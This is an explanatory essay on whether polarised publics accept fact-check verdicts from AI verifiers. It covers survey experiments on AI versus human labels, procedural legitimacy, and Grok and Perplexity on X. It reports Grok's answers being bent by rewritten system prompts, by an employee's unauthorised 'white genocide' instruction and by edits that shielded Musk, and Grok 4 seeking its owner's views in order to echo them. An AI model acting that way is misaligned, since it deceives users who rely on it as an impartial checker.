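# Will a divided public accept the verdicts of AI verifiers?

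## What it means for a public to accept a verifier's verdict

People depend on others to check what they cannot check themselves. Election officials count votes, statistical agencies publish the unemployment rate, health agencies assess vaccines, and fact-checkers rule on rumours. AI systems now also check claims on social media, write correction notes and audit other AI systems. A *verifier* is any person, body or system that states publicly whether a claim, a count or a system meets a standard. The *verdict* is its conclusion, such as "false", "counted correctly" or "safe to release". Even a correct verdict may not settle a dispute, because the people it goes against may refuse to accept it.

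In June 2025, under a post on the social network X about faltering support for the Democratic Party, a user asked the chatbot Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to The Independent, Grok answered that the data suggested right-wing political violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Gizmodo printed the answer's caveats, which were that left-wing violence was rising but often aimed at property, that biased reporting might skew perceptions, and that definitions of violence varied. Elon Musk, who owns both X and Grok's maker, xAI, replied that the answer was "objectively false", that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and that he was working on it. Another user then asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk. According to Xataka On's *'Major Fail'*, Grok kept to its original verdict and cited academic and think-tank data.

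Musk objected to where the answer came from but offered no rival count of attacks. He made the same complaint within days, after Grok linked a conservative account to right-wing extremism and the account's owner insisted that Grok was lying. Musk called the chatbot's sources terrible and announced an update that week, Futurism reported. He therefore had the power to change the verifier whose verdicts he rejected. Conservatives had already accused Grok of favouring liberals. Their opponents also had grounds for suspicion. In February 2025, according to PolitiFact, X users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about spreaders of misinformation to avoid naming Musk. A *contested public* is a population like this one, split into camps that expect opposite verdicts and suspect each other of controlling the verifier.

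### Trust and trustworthiness

A verifier's *trustworthiness* is how reliable and honest it is, and *trust* is how reliable and honest people believe it to be. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that people talk endlessly in public debate about trust but hardly at all about trustworthiness. Trust is easier to study. A 2007 British poll, for instance, found that 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. But such figures record attitudes to whole professions, and those attitudes can differ from what the evidence supports. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed their children to measles. Trustworthiness is hard to measure directly because untrustworthy people have to hide it.

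O'Neill also noted that governments had tightened audits, targets and reporting rules for twenty or thirty years while polls generally showed trust falling, which counts against the hope that more checking will bring more trust. Part of her explanation is that much of the resulting evidence is useless to non-experts. A hospital consent form may protect the doctor from liability, but a patient who cannot understand it learns nothing from it about whether to trust the doctor. Similarly, publishing a chatbot's error rate would not help ordinary users decide whether to trust it if they could not assess the figure.

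### Why accuracy persuades only people who believe in it

Suppose a reader is 70% sure that a claim is true, and a verifier calls it false. The reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to work out how far their belief should fall. To do this, they need to estimate the share of true claims that this verifier calls false (T) and the share of false claims that it calls false (F).

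belief afterwards = (0.7 × T) ÷ (0.7 × T + 0.3 × F)

A reader is 70% confident in a claim, and the verifier calls it false. If the reader thinks the verifier calls 10% of true claims false and catches 90% of false ones, their confidence should fall to 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. If the reader instead thinks the verifier is hostile and calls 80% of true claims from their side false, but still catches 90% of false ones, their confidence should fall only to 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.27), or about 67%.

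| What the reader thinks of the verifier | T | F | Belief after the verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | 90% | about 21% |
| Hostile to the reader's side | 80% | 90% | about 67% |
| Friendly to the reader's side | 5% | 60% | about 16% |

The formula uses the reader's estimates of the verifier's error rates, not the real rates, so two people who start from the same belief and read the same verdict can end 46 percentage points apart without either of them reasoning badly. Being very accurate doesn't make a verifier more persuasive to readers who think it hostile. The reader expects the friendly verifier to miss four false claims in ten, yet its verdict of "false" is the most persuasive of the three verifiers', because the reader thinks it would hardly ever reject a true claim from its own side. Its verdict of "true" is less persuasive, and would raise the reader's belief from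 70% to about 85%, compared with about 95% for the verifier the reader thinks accurate.

Real readers are seldom certain what kind of verifier they face. Suppose a reader is 70% confident in a claim and thinks the verifier is equally likely to be accurate or hostile. After a verdict of "false", the reader's belief in the claim falls to about 54%, but their belief that the verifier is hostile rises from 50% to about 71%, because a hostile verifier was more likely to issue that verdict. An unwelcome verdict can therefore persuade people somewhat while reducing their trust in the verifier. This is one possible source of the winner effect, in which trust rises among people whose side won and falls among those whose side lost.

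Expected bias does seem to matter roughly as the arithmetic suggests, though people do not literally compute any of this. In *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008) ran two experiments on authorities from a rival group, one measuring acceptance of their decisions and the other intentions to protest. They argued that expectations of bias play a key role in both. Much of the public argument about verifiers is in effect about T and F. Musk's post gave his followers a reason to raise their estimate of T. The machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people, would lower that estimate.

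### Accepting a verdict without believing it

People can accept a verdict without being persuaded by it. A losing party in court may still think the judge is wrong and pay anyway. *Legitimacy* here means people's belief that a verifier has the right to decide, which leads them to accept verdicts they dislike. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who has studied the sources of this belief for decades, attributes it to fair procedure. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and colleagues divide fair procedure into voice (a chance to put one's case), neutrality, trust and respectful treatment. MacCoun (2005) reviewed three decades of research and likewise concluded that citizens care deeply about process even when the outcome is unfavourable.

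Tyler, in *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), used survey experiments to test how much procedure matters when people dislike the result. A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to see or hear different versions of something. The groups are therefore alike on average in other respects, and researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the difference in versions. Tyler's interviewers telephoned 502 people in the San Francisco Bay Area and described an imaginary committee of Congress considering federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions. The descriptions varied in whether the committee represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether it held open hearings or met behind closed doors, and whether it recommended ending the aid or allowing it. Respondents had already given their own opinion on the issue, so Tyler knew whether the committee's recommendation matched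 it.

Both balance and open hearings made respondents more willing to vote for a candidate who backed the committee's decision. But agreement with the decision accounted for about five times as much of the variation in answers as the two procedural features together. In a second experiment, with another 502 people and a job-training programme for Black Americans, agreement accounted for a little over twice as much. Tyler himself warned against exaggerating the effect of procedure.

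In his data, respondents who liked the outcome also rated the procedure as fairer, and in the abortion experiment, liking the outcome affected their ratings nearly as much as whether the committee was in fact balanced. A verifier with scrupulous procedures therefore cannot assume that the losing side will see them as scrupulous. Also, people can obey a law Congress makes while disagreeing with it. His findings therefore carry over fairly well to a vote count, where the loser only has to concede, but less well to a fact-check, which readers have to believe.

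In a *conjoint* experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between two options whose attributes vary at random, and researchers estimate how much each attribute changes the chance that people choose an option. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, gave 1,919 American job seekers eight such choices each between AI hiring systems. The systems differed in who made the final decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human alternative from the start, human review after a rejection, or an independent bias audit.

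Involving a human in the decision made respondents about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, roughly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A right to human review added about 16 points and the bias audit about 7. Respondents did not want review more from a system that made more mistakes, as they should have if they valued it only for correcting them. This fits Tyler's view that people value procedure partly for its own sake, though respondents may also have doubted that a review would work in a system that errs so often.

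The method's limits matter especially for a divided public. Respondents only said which system they would choose, and they could not refuse both. They came from an online panel that does not represent job seekers generally. The researchers also told them the error rate, whereas outside an experiment the public would have to believe whoever announced that figure.

### Four measures that come apart

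Studies of whether people "accept" verdicts measure at least four different things: stated trust in the verifier, change of belief about the claim, change of behaviour, and acceptance of an unwelcome decision. Researchers and journalists often mistakenly treat one as evidence of another. For the reader who gave even odds on a hostile verifier, researchers would record a failure if they asked about trust but a modest success if they asked about the claim.

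Stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour, as O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argued from everyday examples. People tell pollsters that they mistrust institutions and then drink the tap water, take the medicines and call the police. She called this "active trust" and thought it better evidence than words, with one important exception: where people have no alternative, what they do reveals little about whom they trust. Job seekers may be close to that position. On five-point scales, Wang and colleagues found that belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring averaged 2.85 and intention to apply to employers who use it averaged 3.24. About 8% of respondents doubted its legitimacy and meant to apply anyway. An employer who counted applications would take these people for satisfied customers. (Even this is only intended behaviour, which is what most surveys can reach.)

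A verifier in a divided public most needs people to accept decisions they dislike, and this acceptance is hard to measure. Tyler and Rasinski (1991), in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, reanalysed a survey that had asked Americans to name the political group they most disliked and to imagine it demonstrating in their neighbourhood. Some 14% thought it likely that they would try to stop the demonstration even if that meant breaking the law, compared with 12% when they imagined that the Supreme Court had allowed it. People who thought the Court's procedures fair also tended to support the Court as an institution (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match). Support for the Court was only weakly related to acceptance of the ruling (a correlation of 0.15, or about 2% of the variation). Respondents had to imagine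 both the demonstration and the ruling, and few were inclined to break the law in the first place, so the true link could be stronger. Still, a study that measured only support for the Court would have missed how weakly it was related to acceptance.

People can also trust an institution more without feeling more obliged to obey it. In a survey that accompanied his experiments, Tyler found that people who thought Congress's decisions favoured them trusted Congress more but felt no greater duty to obey its laws. Those who thought Congress was neutral reported both more trust and a greater duty to obey.

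*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from a randomised experiment with 181 participants. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues, and a visualisation showed those experiences beside predicted support for each policy. Using the visualisation raised trust and perceived legitimacy, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. That is the right test, since people readily approve of decisions they wanted. But the Supreme Court survey is a reason not to assume that greater perceived legitimacy would lead to compliance.

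### When acceptance is a mistake

None of these measures shows whether people *should* have accepted the verdict. O'Neill considered it uncontroversial that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill wrote, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life"; the aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. A design that made people more likely to accept every verdict, right or wrong, would fail by this standard, even if it scored well in a survey.

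The point is urgent for AI verifiers because they still make plain mistakes. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims, sometimes after Full Fact had published its own checks. A month later Grok repeatedly identified an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot answered that the evidence was insufficient. The X users who mocked Grok's verdict were right not to accept it.

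## The same fact-check attributed to a machine or to a person

Few readers can repeat the work behind a fact-check, so they judge it partly by who did it. If partisans discount verdicts from checkers they think are hostile, a checker that belongs to no party might persuade people whom a journalist cannot. Researchers test this idea with survey experiments, in which some participants read that a person produced a fact-check and others read that an AI produced the same one. In many of these experiments no AI did any checking, so the results reflect what the public thought of AI at the time rather than how well any particular model checks facts.

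### Two opposite beliefs about machines

An AI label should help if readers apply the machine heuristic and expect less bias. But many people believe that machines miss context, and a political fact-check often depends on what a speaker meant. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on how people and machines interact, covers both tendencies. In *algorithm appreciation*, people prefer a machine's judgement to a person's, particularly on analytical and predictive tasks. In *algorithm aversion*, they discount a machine's advice after seeing it make a few errors. People are also reluctant to let machines settle moral questions, because they think machines lack empathy and moral understanding.

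*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured whether 291 American adults thought AI was objective and accurate, and whether they thought it lacked human judgement. Participants saw six headlines as social media posts, with labels from either an AI or human fact-checkers. A verdict of "false" came with a reference to contradicting evidence, a note that the post's wording was suspicious, or no explanation. On average, participants trusted the AI and the humans about equally. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, this was because participants held both beliefs about AI, and the two offset each other. Liao suggested that this could explain why earlier comparisons of AI and human checkers had given inconsistent results.

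The experiment also revealed a trade-off for designers. Participants understood the explanation that cited evidence better than the one about wording, but it was also more likely to bring to mind the belief that algorithms lack human judgement. They trusted machines more to spot telltale phrasing and people more to piece evidence together. Although the experiment found equal trust in both types of checker, it could easily have missed a small advantage for either. With roughly 145 people per type, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

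People can hold the favourable stereotype about machines and still think less of a machine's work. *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) compared checks by a human, an AI and the two together, with 480 participants. It also varied the topic (health or society) and whether the correction supplied facts or pointed out faulty logic. The AI and joint checks both evoked the machine heuristic more strongly than the human check did. Yet participants rated the AI check lower in quality and viewed it more negatively, while they rated the joint check higher in quality. Perhaps a human's involvement eases the worry that machines lack judgement while preserving the impression of objectivity. The job seekers who strongly preferred hiring systems with a human in the decision may have reasoned similarly.

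### Small effects, except among people who distrust the news

In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) measured how much a warning changes trust in the claim itself. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw eight posts, half of them false. Depending on the group, the false posts carried no warning or a warning from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four warnings reduced trust in the false posts. The AI warning had the largest effect, at 0.43 standard deviations, and the platform's had the smallest, at 0.27, but the difference between the AI and fact-checker warnings could be due to chance. The warnings affected intentions to share less than trust, perhaps because few participants wanted to share the posts anyway.

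Among participants who distrusted news organisations, the AI warning reduced trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of warnings attributed to fact-checkers (0.21) or other users (0.20). The AI warning had no advantage among participants who trusted news organisations. Political leaning did not reliably change the effect of any warning. Warnings attributed to AI may therefore help most with people who distrust journalists, whatever their politics. This is plausible, since readers who suspect the press have reason to suspect fact-checkers too.

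Larger experiments also suggest that the label matters little for most people. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with a total of 3,978 people. They told some participants that an AI had written the fact-check or had retrieved one written by a person. The fact-checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones, even people who had no favourable attitude to AI beforehand. In some cases Republicans perceived less political bias when they knew that an AI had played a part. Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on policy arguments rather than fact-checks, with 1,601 Americans. The AI label did not stop the messages from persuading, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*.

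Fact-checks actually written by a chatbot did less well in an early trial. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), checks by ChatGPT 3.5 did not reliably help participants tell true political headlines from false ones. That model is long obsolete, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Explaining how the checker works

In *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?*, Wang and Ophir (2026) gave the machine heuristic a harder test. Their 526 participants saw a political influencer attack a news outlet on social media, and then a fact-check attributed to an AI or a human. Having the same political identity as the influencer affected how accurate participants thought the post was, how credible they found the checker, how much they trusted the outlet and whether they would share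 the post. The fact-check was no more effective when attributed to an AI, even among participants who believed strongly in the machine heuristic. But explaining the fact-checking process narrowed the partisan gap in how credible participants found the checker.

Tyler's work on procedure would predict something like this. A short account of how a checker works also partly addresses O'Neill's complaint about evidence that is useless to non-experts, because most readers can follow it. Liao's participants also preferred some explanation to none. Still, the gain was in the checker's credibility, not in belief about the claim. A gap between two sides can also narrow because the side that favoured the checker comes to trust it less, which would not be much of a success.

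The sources a checker cites are part of its explanation and carry their own political signals. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation followed by an AI's verdict, which cited a source from the reader's own side, the other side, or a third party. Citing a source from the reader's side made the correction more effective when the false story also favoured that side. Readers seem to give extra weight to a source that contradicts a story favouring its own side. A fact-checking system could exploit this by choosing citations to suit each reader's politics, but readers who compared their results would then have good reason to suspect manipulation.

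### Why the Colorado and Florida results differ

Two teams have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about politics and AI labels. One of them, Shan, Thatcher and Wattal, ran two online experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*. Posts about climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes came with an AI check, a human check or no check, and appeared to come from news sources with good or poor reputations. AI checks reduced belief in false posts more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and relied more on the news source's reputation. Thatcher suggested that conservatives trust humans because humans are familiar and predictable.

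By contrast, Moon and Kahlor (2025) found in *Fact-checking in the age of AI* that an AI label reduced partisan bias. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants read a false Twitter post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that accused either the Democrats or the Republicans of wrongdoing. They then read a refutation that cited either human scientists or an AI, and rated how credible the messages and their sources were. When the refutation cited an AI, these ratings depended less on whether the post had attacked the participant's own party.

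The teams may well disagree because they measured different things. Shan and colleagues asked how believable the post was, while Moon and Kahlor's main result concerned the credibility of the fact-check. Their political comparisons also differed, since the Colorado study compared progressives with conservatives and the Florida study compared verdicts that helped a participant's party with verdicts that hurt it. Country is an unlikely explanation, because Shan and colleagues ran the same basic design in both countries and reported one overall pattern.

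A made-up example shows how both results could be true. Suppose partisans on each side rate a human's fact-check 5 out of 7 when it clears their own party and 3 when it clears the other, but rate an AI's check 4 in both cases. The partisan bias has disappeared, but the average rating is still 4, and the ratings don't show whether anyone has stopped believing the false post. It might be that only progressives revise their beliefs.

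An earlier experiment by Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang supports this reading. They tested four kinds of checker on 645 Americans (the sample size comes from the Institute for Public Relations). The University of Florida's *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process* reports that participants trusted human experts most overall, but that their ratings of experts depended more on which party the correction helped than their ratings of AI or ordinary users did. They considered ordinary users the least reliable, even though those ratings were less partisan. A verifier can therefore seem impartial without seeming credible, and vice versa.

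The claims tested may also matter, though this explanation is weaker than the one about outcomes. Every post in the Florida experiment accused a political party, so an apolitical label had more partisan feeling to reduce than in Colorado, where the posts concerned issues. But Wang and Ophir's material was at least as partisan as Florida's, and their AI label made the fact-check no more effective.

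Conservatives' reaction to the word "AI" could also have changed over time. The Colorado posts drew on news from 2020 and 2022. In a 2020 experiment by another team, AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false stories. Because of that result, Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, expected AI to do worse than fact-checkers among Republicans, but found the reverse. In September 2025, 1,450 Republicans scrolled through invented posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Participants who engaged with at least one post engaged with 57.5% of the unlabeled false posts. An AI label cut this by 2.3 percentage points, a label from other users by 2.1 points, and one from fact-checkers by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

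The AI's 1.3-point lead over fact-checkers held up in several further analyses, but it is very small. Engagement included comments, some of which may have been hostile to the post. When Hegemann added back the 241 people who had engaged with nothing, the fact-checkers' label also had a significant effect, of 1.5 points. Hegemann suggested in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025) that Republicans may see AI as less biased than other checkers, but the experiment did not measure this. It also included no Democrats, so it cannot show whether progressives would have responded even more strongly to the AI label.

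On balance, the difference in outcomes best explains the clash, though the passage of time may also have contributed. The Colorado claim about progressives also rests on only 370 people, divided between two countries and two political camps. In Horne's much larger sample, the AI warning did slightly better among conservatives, though not reliably so. It would be unwise to design a fact-checking system assuming that AI labels work only on the left.

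### Warnings from checkers whom people distrust

People who distrust fact-checkers still respond to their warnings, though less than people do on average. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants saw true and false news posts, either without warnings or with warnings on most of the false ones. Warnings from professional fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among the participants who distrusted fact-checkers most, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that the researchers saw no sign of a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to correct.

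The most distrustful participants moved nearly half as far as the average. A reader certain that a checker was hostile should hardly have moved at all, so the result suggests that these participants were less certain than they claimed. Martel and Rand thought that politically engaged Republicans might express distrust without deep conviction because they had picked up *elite cues*, statements in which party leaders or other prominent figures tell followers whether to trust a verifier. Survey answers may partly repeat such statements. The researchers also suggested that a warning may prompt people to think harder about the headline, or make them fear for their reputation if they endorse it. Fear for reputation would fit the results, because distrust weakened the effect on sharing, which others can see, less than the effect on belief.

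Participants in those experiments had to rely on their own suspicions about fact-checkers. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, made the bias explicit. In April 2024 they told some of their 216 American participants about a "Blue Fact-Checker" that leaned liberal and often called conservative politicians' statements false, and others about a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite bias. A third group had no checker. Everyone rated the accuracy of six real and six false headlines on a seven-point scale, and the two checkers attached identical warnings to the false ones.

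| Participants' ratings of false headlines (1 = very inaccurate, 7 = very accurate) | No checker | Checker from own side | Checker from other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false headlines | 3.31 | 2.34 | 2.31 |
| Headlines that favoured the participant's side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Headlines that favoured the other side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

The most informative result is in the middle row, where participants' ratings of claims they wanted to believe fell almost as much when an openly hostile checker rejected them as when a friendly one did. In the bottom row, only the checker from the other side had a statistically significant effect, probably because it was rejecting a claim that helped its own side. This pattern was clear among conservatives but not among liberals.

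However, each warning included a message drawn from a published fact-check as well as a verdict, so participants could respond to the content and ignore who sent it. The checkers were also fictional, so no politician had ever attacked them. And with about 70 people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate penalty for a hostile checker.

The same resilience appears when a modern AI actually does the checking. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model. They instructed one to reflect left-leaning principles and search outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and gave the other right-leaning instructions and outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about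 each headline, and then rated their trust in it again. Participants in the first experiment used both chatbots, while those in the second chose one.

Both chatbots lowered trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones. A chatbot's perceived politics made no difference to its effect on false headlines. It mattered only when the chatbot confirmed a true headline that was politically distant from the participant. Trust then rose less if the chatbot was distant too. Participants also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive. People who had just questioned a chatbot may have felt they ought to revise their answer, which would inflate all of these effects. Even so, the study gives little support to the idea that partisans simply dismiss an AI from the other side, and good reason to worry about errors by an AI they consult.

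### What experiments with an unnamed AI leave out

The "AI" in most label experiments has no name, owner or history, so participants can judge it by the machine heuristic. An actual chatbot belongs to a company whose politics they may dislike. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how people respond to a chatbot after hearing about such politics. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. One group first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, and saw a picture of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the company that makes it, with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was more likely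 to oppose.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without the warning and 22% with it. Participants who saw the warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, and the warning worked on Democrats and Republicans alike. Most of the persuasive effect remained, but participants saw only one short message. Musk's followers have repeatedly read such complaints about chatbots from someone they admire, and a single-session experiment can't show how that affects them.

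Naming an AI system as the source of an assessment need not weaken its influence. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) told some of their 1,000 participants that ChatGPT had assessed a headline's credibility, and showed others a rating of media bias from the news service Ground News. Conservatives gave less weight to Ground News than liberals and moderates did, while ChatGPT's assessments had fairly similar effects across the political spectrum. But the ChatGPT label concerned a headline's accuracy and the Ground News label concerned political slant, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attributing an assessment to a machine.

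Short experiments also give participants little chance to see a checker make mistakes. Horne and Lee's team put warnings only on false posts, so every warning was correct. On a real platform, users see mistakes and share screenshots of them, and algorithm aversion develops under these conditions. Participants also don't usually choose whether to consult a checker. Users of X do, and preliminary research cited by He and colleagues suggests that Republicans tend to ask Grok rather than its rival Perplexity. The people who most distrust a checker may therefore never read a verdict that would have persuaded them.

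## Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers on X

Users of X can pick which AI checks a post. Someone who doubts a post replies to it, tags Grok or Perplexity, and asks something like "is this true?" The chatbot usually answers within seconds in the same thread, where other readers can see it. Unlike the unnamed AI in most label experiments, both chatbots have owners and reputations. The person who wrote the post has no say in which one the doubter tags.

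According to the news site Indicator, users sent Grok that question more often than any other message in the six months after X built it in, in March 2025. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined a random sample of 169,137 requests from Grok's first twelve weeks on the platform. About 80% were replies in existing threads. Some 18% asked Grok to verify something, 37% asked for information, and 12.5% tried to draw it into a debate, for instance by asking who was right. (Another AI model sorted the requests and sometimes disagreed with human annotators, so these shares are approximate.)

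More than three-quarters of the users asked Grok only once, and its answers rarely reached anyone else, so most users had little chance to learn from experience how reliable it was. Its reputation must come largely from other sources, including people's opinions of its owner.

### Who can change the answers

Musk's company xAI, now part of his rocket firm SpaceX, makes Grok. Perplexity comes from a company of the same name, whose backers include Amazon, according to The Daily Beast's *Even Trump’s Own Chatbot Is Too Woke for Him*. Each company can change its chatbot's answers by retraining the underlying model or, much faster, by rewriting the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question.

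According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the New York Times tested the effect of such rewriting by comparing Grok's answers to 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Its reporters also asked the question about political violence that had annoyed Musk in June 2025. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". On X in June, it had named the right as the more violent side, but under the 6 July prompt it named the left. Someone who asked in each of those months could therefore have received three different answers, although the historical record had barely changed.

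| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the instruction |
| Early July | xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect" | Grok praised Hitler; xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction |
| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | Grok's answers moved further to the right |
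| 15 July | xAI restored an earlier prompt | Grok could again give "politically incorrect" answers |

Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's complaints. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Musk also objected to "legacy media", and another July instruction required Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

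Even so, Musk's control was imprecise. By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers in the Times's test had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses lacked these instructions and answered much more neutrally, which suggests that the instructions caused most of the slant.

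xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can catch some changes. In July 2025 the company explained that Grok 4, when users asked what it thought, had searched for the views of xAI or Musk in order to match them. Willison (2025), a programmer, found the line that xAI had added in response, which told Grok to rely on its own independent analysis. Published prompts are useful to people like Willison, who can explain them to others. But they do not reveal how a company trained its model, and few of the people who ask Grok about a post will ever read them.

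### Who asks which chatbot, and how often the two agree

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity.

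Yet both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters showed the same pattern in earlier research. Members of both parties also asked more often about posts by Republicans. Because users chose which posts to ask about, these figures do not measure how accurate each party's posts are in general.

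| Who rated the same posts | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

On 13.6% of the posts that both chatbots rated, one said the post was true and the other said it was false. On another third of these posts, they differed less sharply. The comparison with human fact-checkers covered only 100 posts, too few to show that Perplexity was better than Grok. The human fact-checkers disagreed with one another more than a third of the time, so many of these posts must have been hard to judge. Replacing the chatbots with professionals would have removed only some of the disagreement.

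Part of Grok's shortfall may come from how X deploys it. In the researchers' tests, the versions of Grok that xAI offers to software developers agreed with the fact-checkers about as much as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. This fits the Times's finding that Grok answered more neutrally without its public instructions, though the versions could differ in other ways, such as how they search for evidence.

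On familiar controversies, Grok differs less from its rivals. PsyPost's *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes research in which Grok affirmed that humans are changing the climate, rejected creationism and judged Donald Trump untruthful, giving reasons similar to those of other chatbots. Scientists and fact-checkers have written about these subjects for years, so different models can draw on much the same material. For a post about this morning's news, there may be little evidence available, and two chatbots may find different parts of it.

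Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's famous owner is an obvious possible reason, and its several public scandals are another, but an experiment with two chatbots cannot separate these causes. The Perplexity result does show that naming the AI need not divide people by party. Perplexity may not have divided them because fewer people had a political opinion of it, though more people could form one later.

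### How accurate newer models are

The chatbots in that study are more than a year old, and their successors vary widely in accuracy. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research institute on disinformation and extremism, tested chatbots' answers to questions about voting in American elections. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84% and Grok 4.3 66%. Overall, 12% of responses could have seriously misled a voter, and another 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline. Even in September 2026, one model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

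These scores are not comparable with the 54.5% from X. Voting rules have official answers, while posts on X often contain new claims or images, and ISD penalised omissions as well as errors. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, for example, AI-generated footage and recycled war videos spread widely on X. Users turned to Grok, which struggled to check them, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Chatbots still made such mistakes in Full Fact's tests in August 2026.

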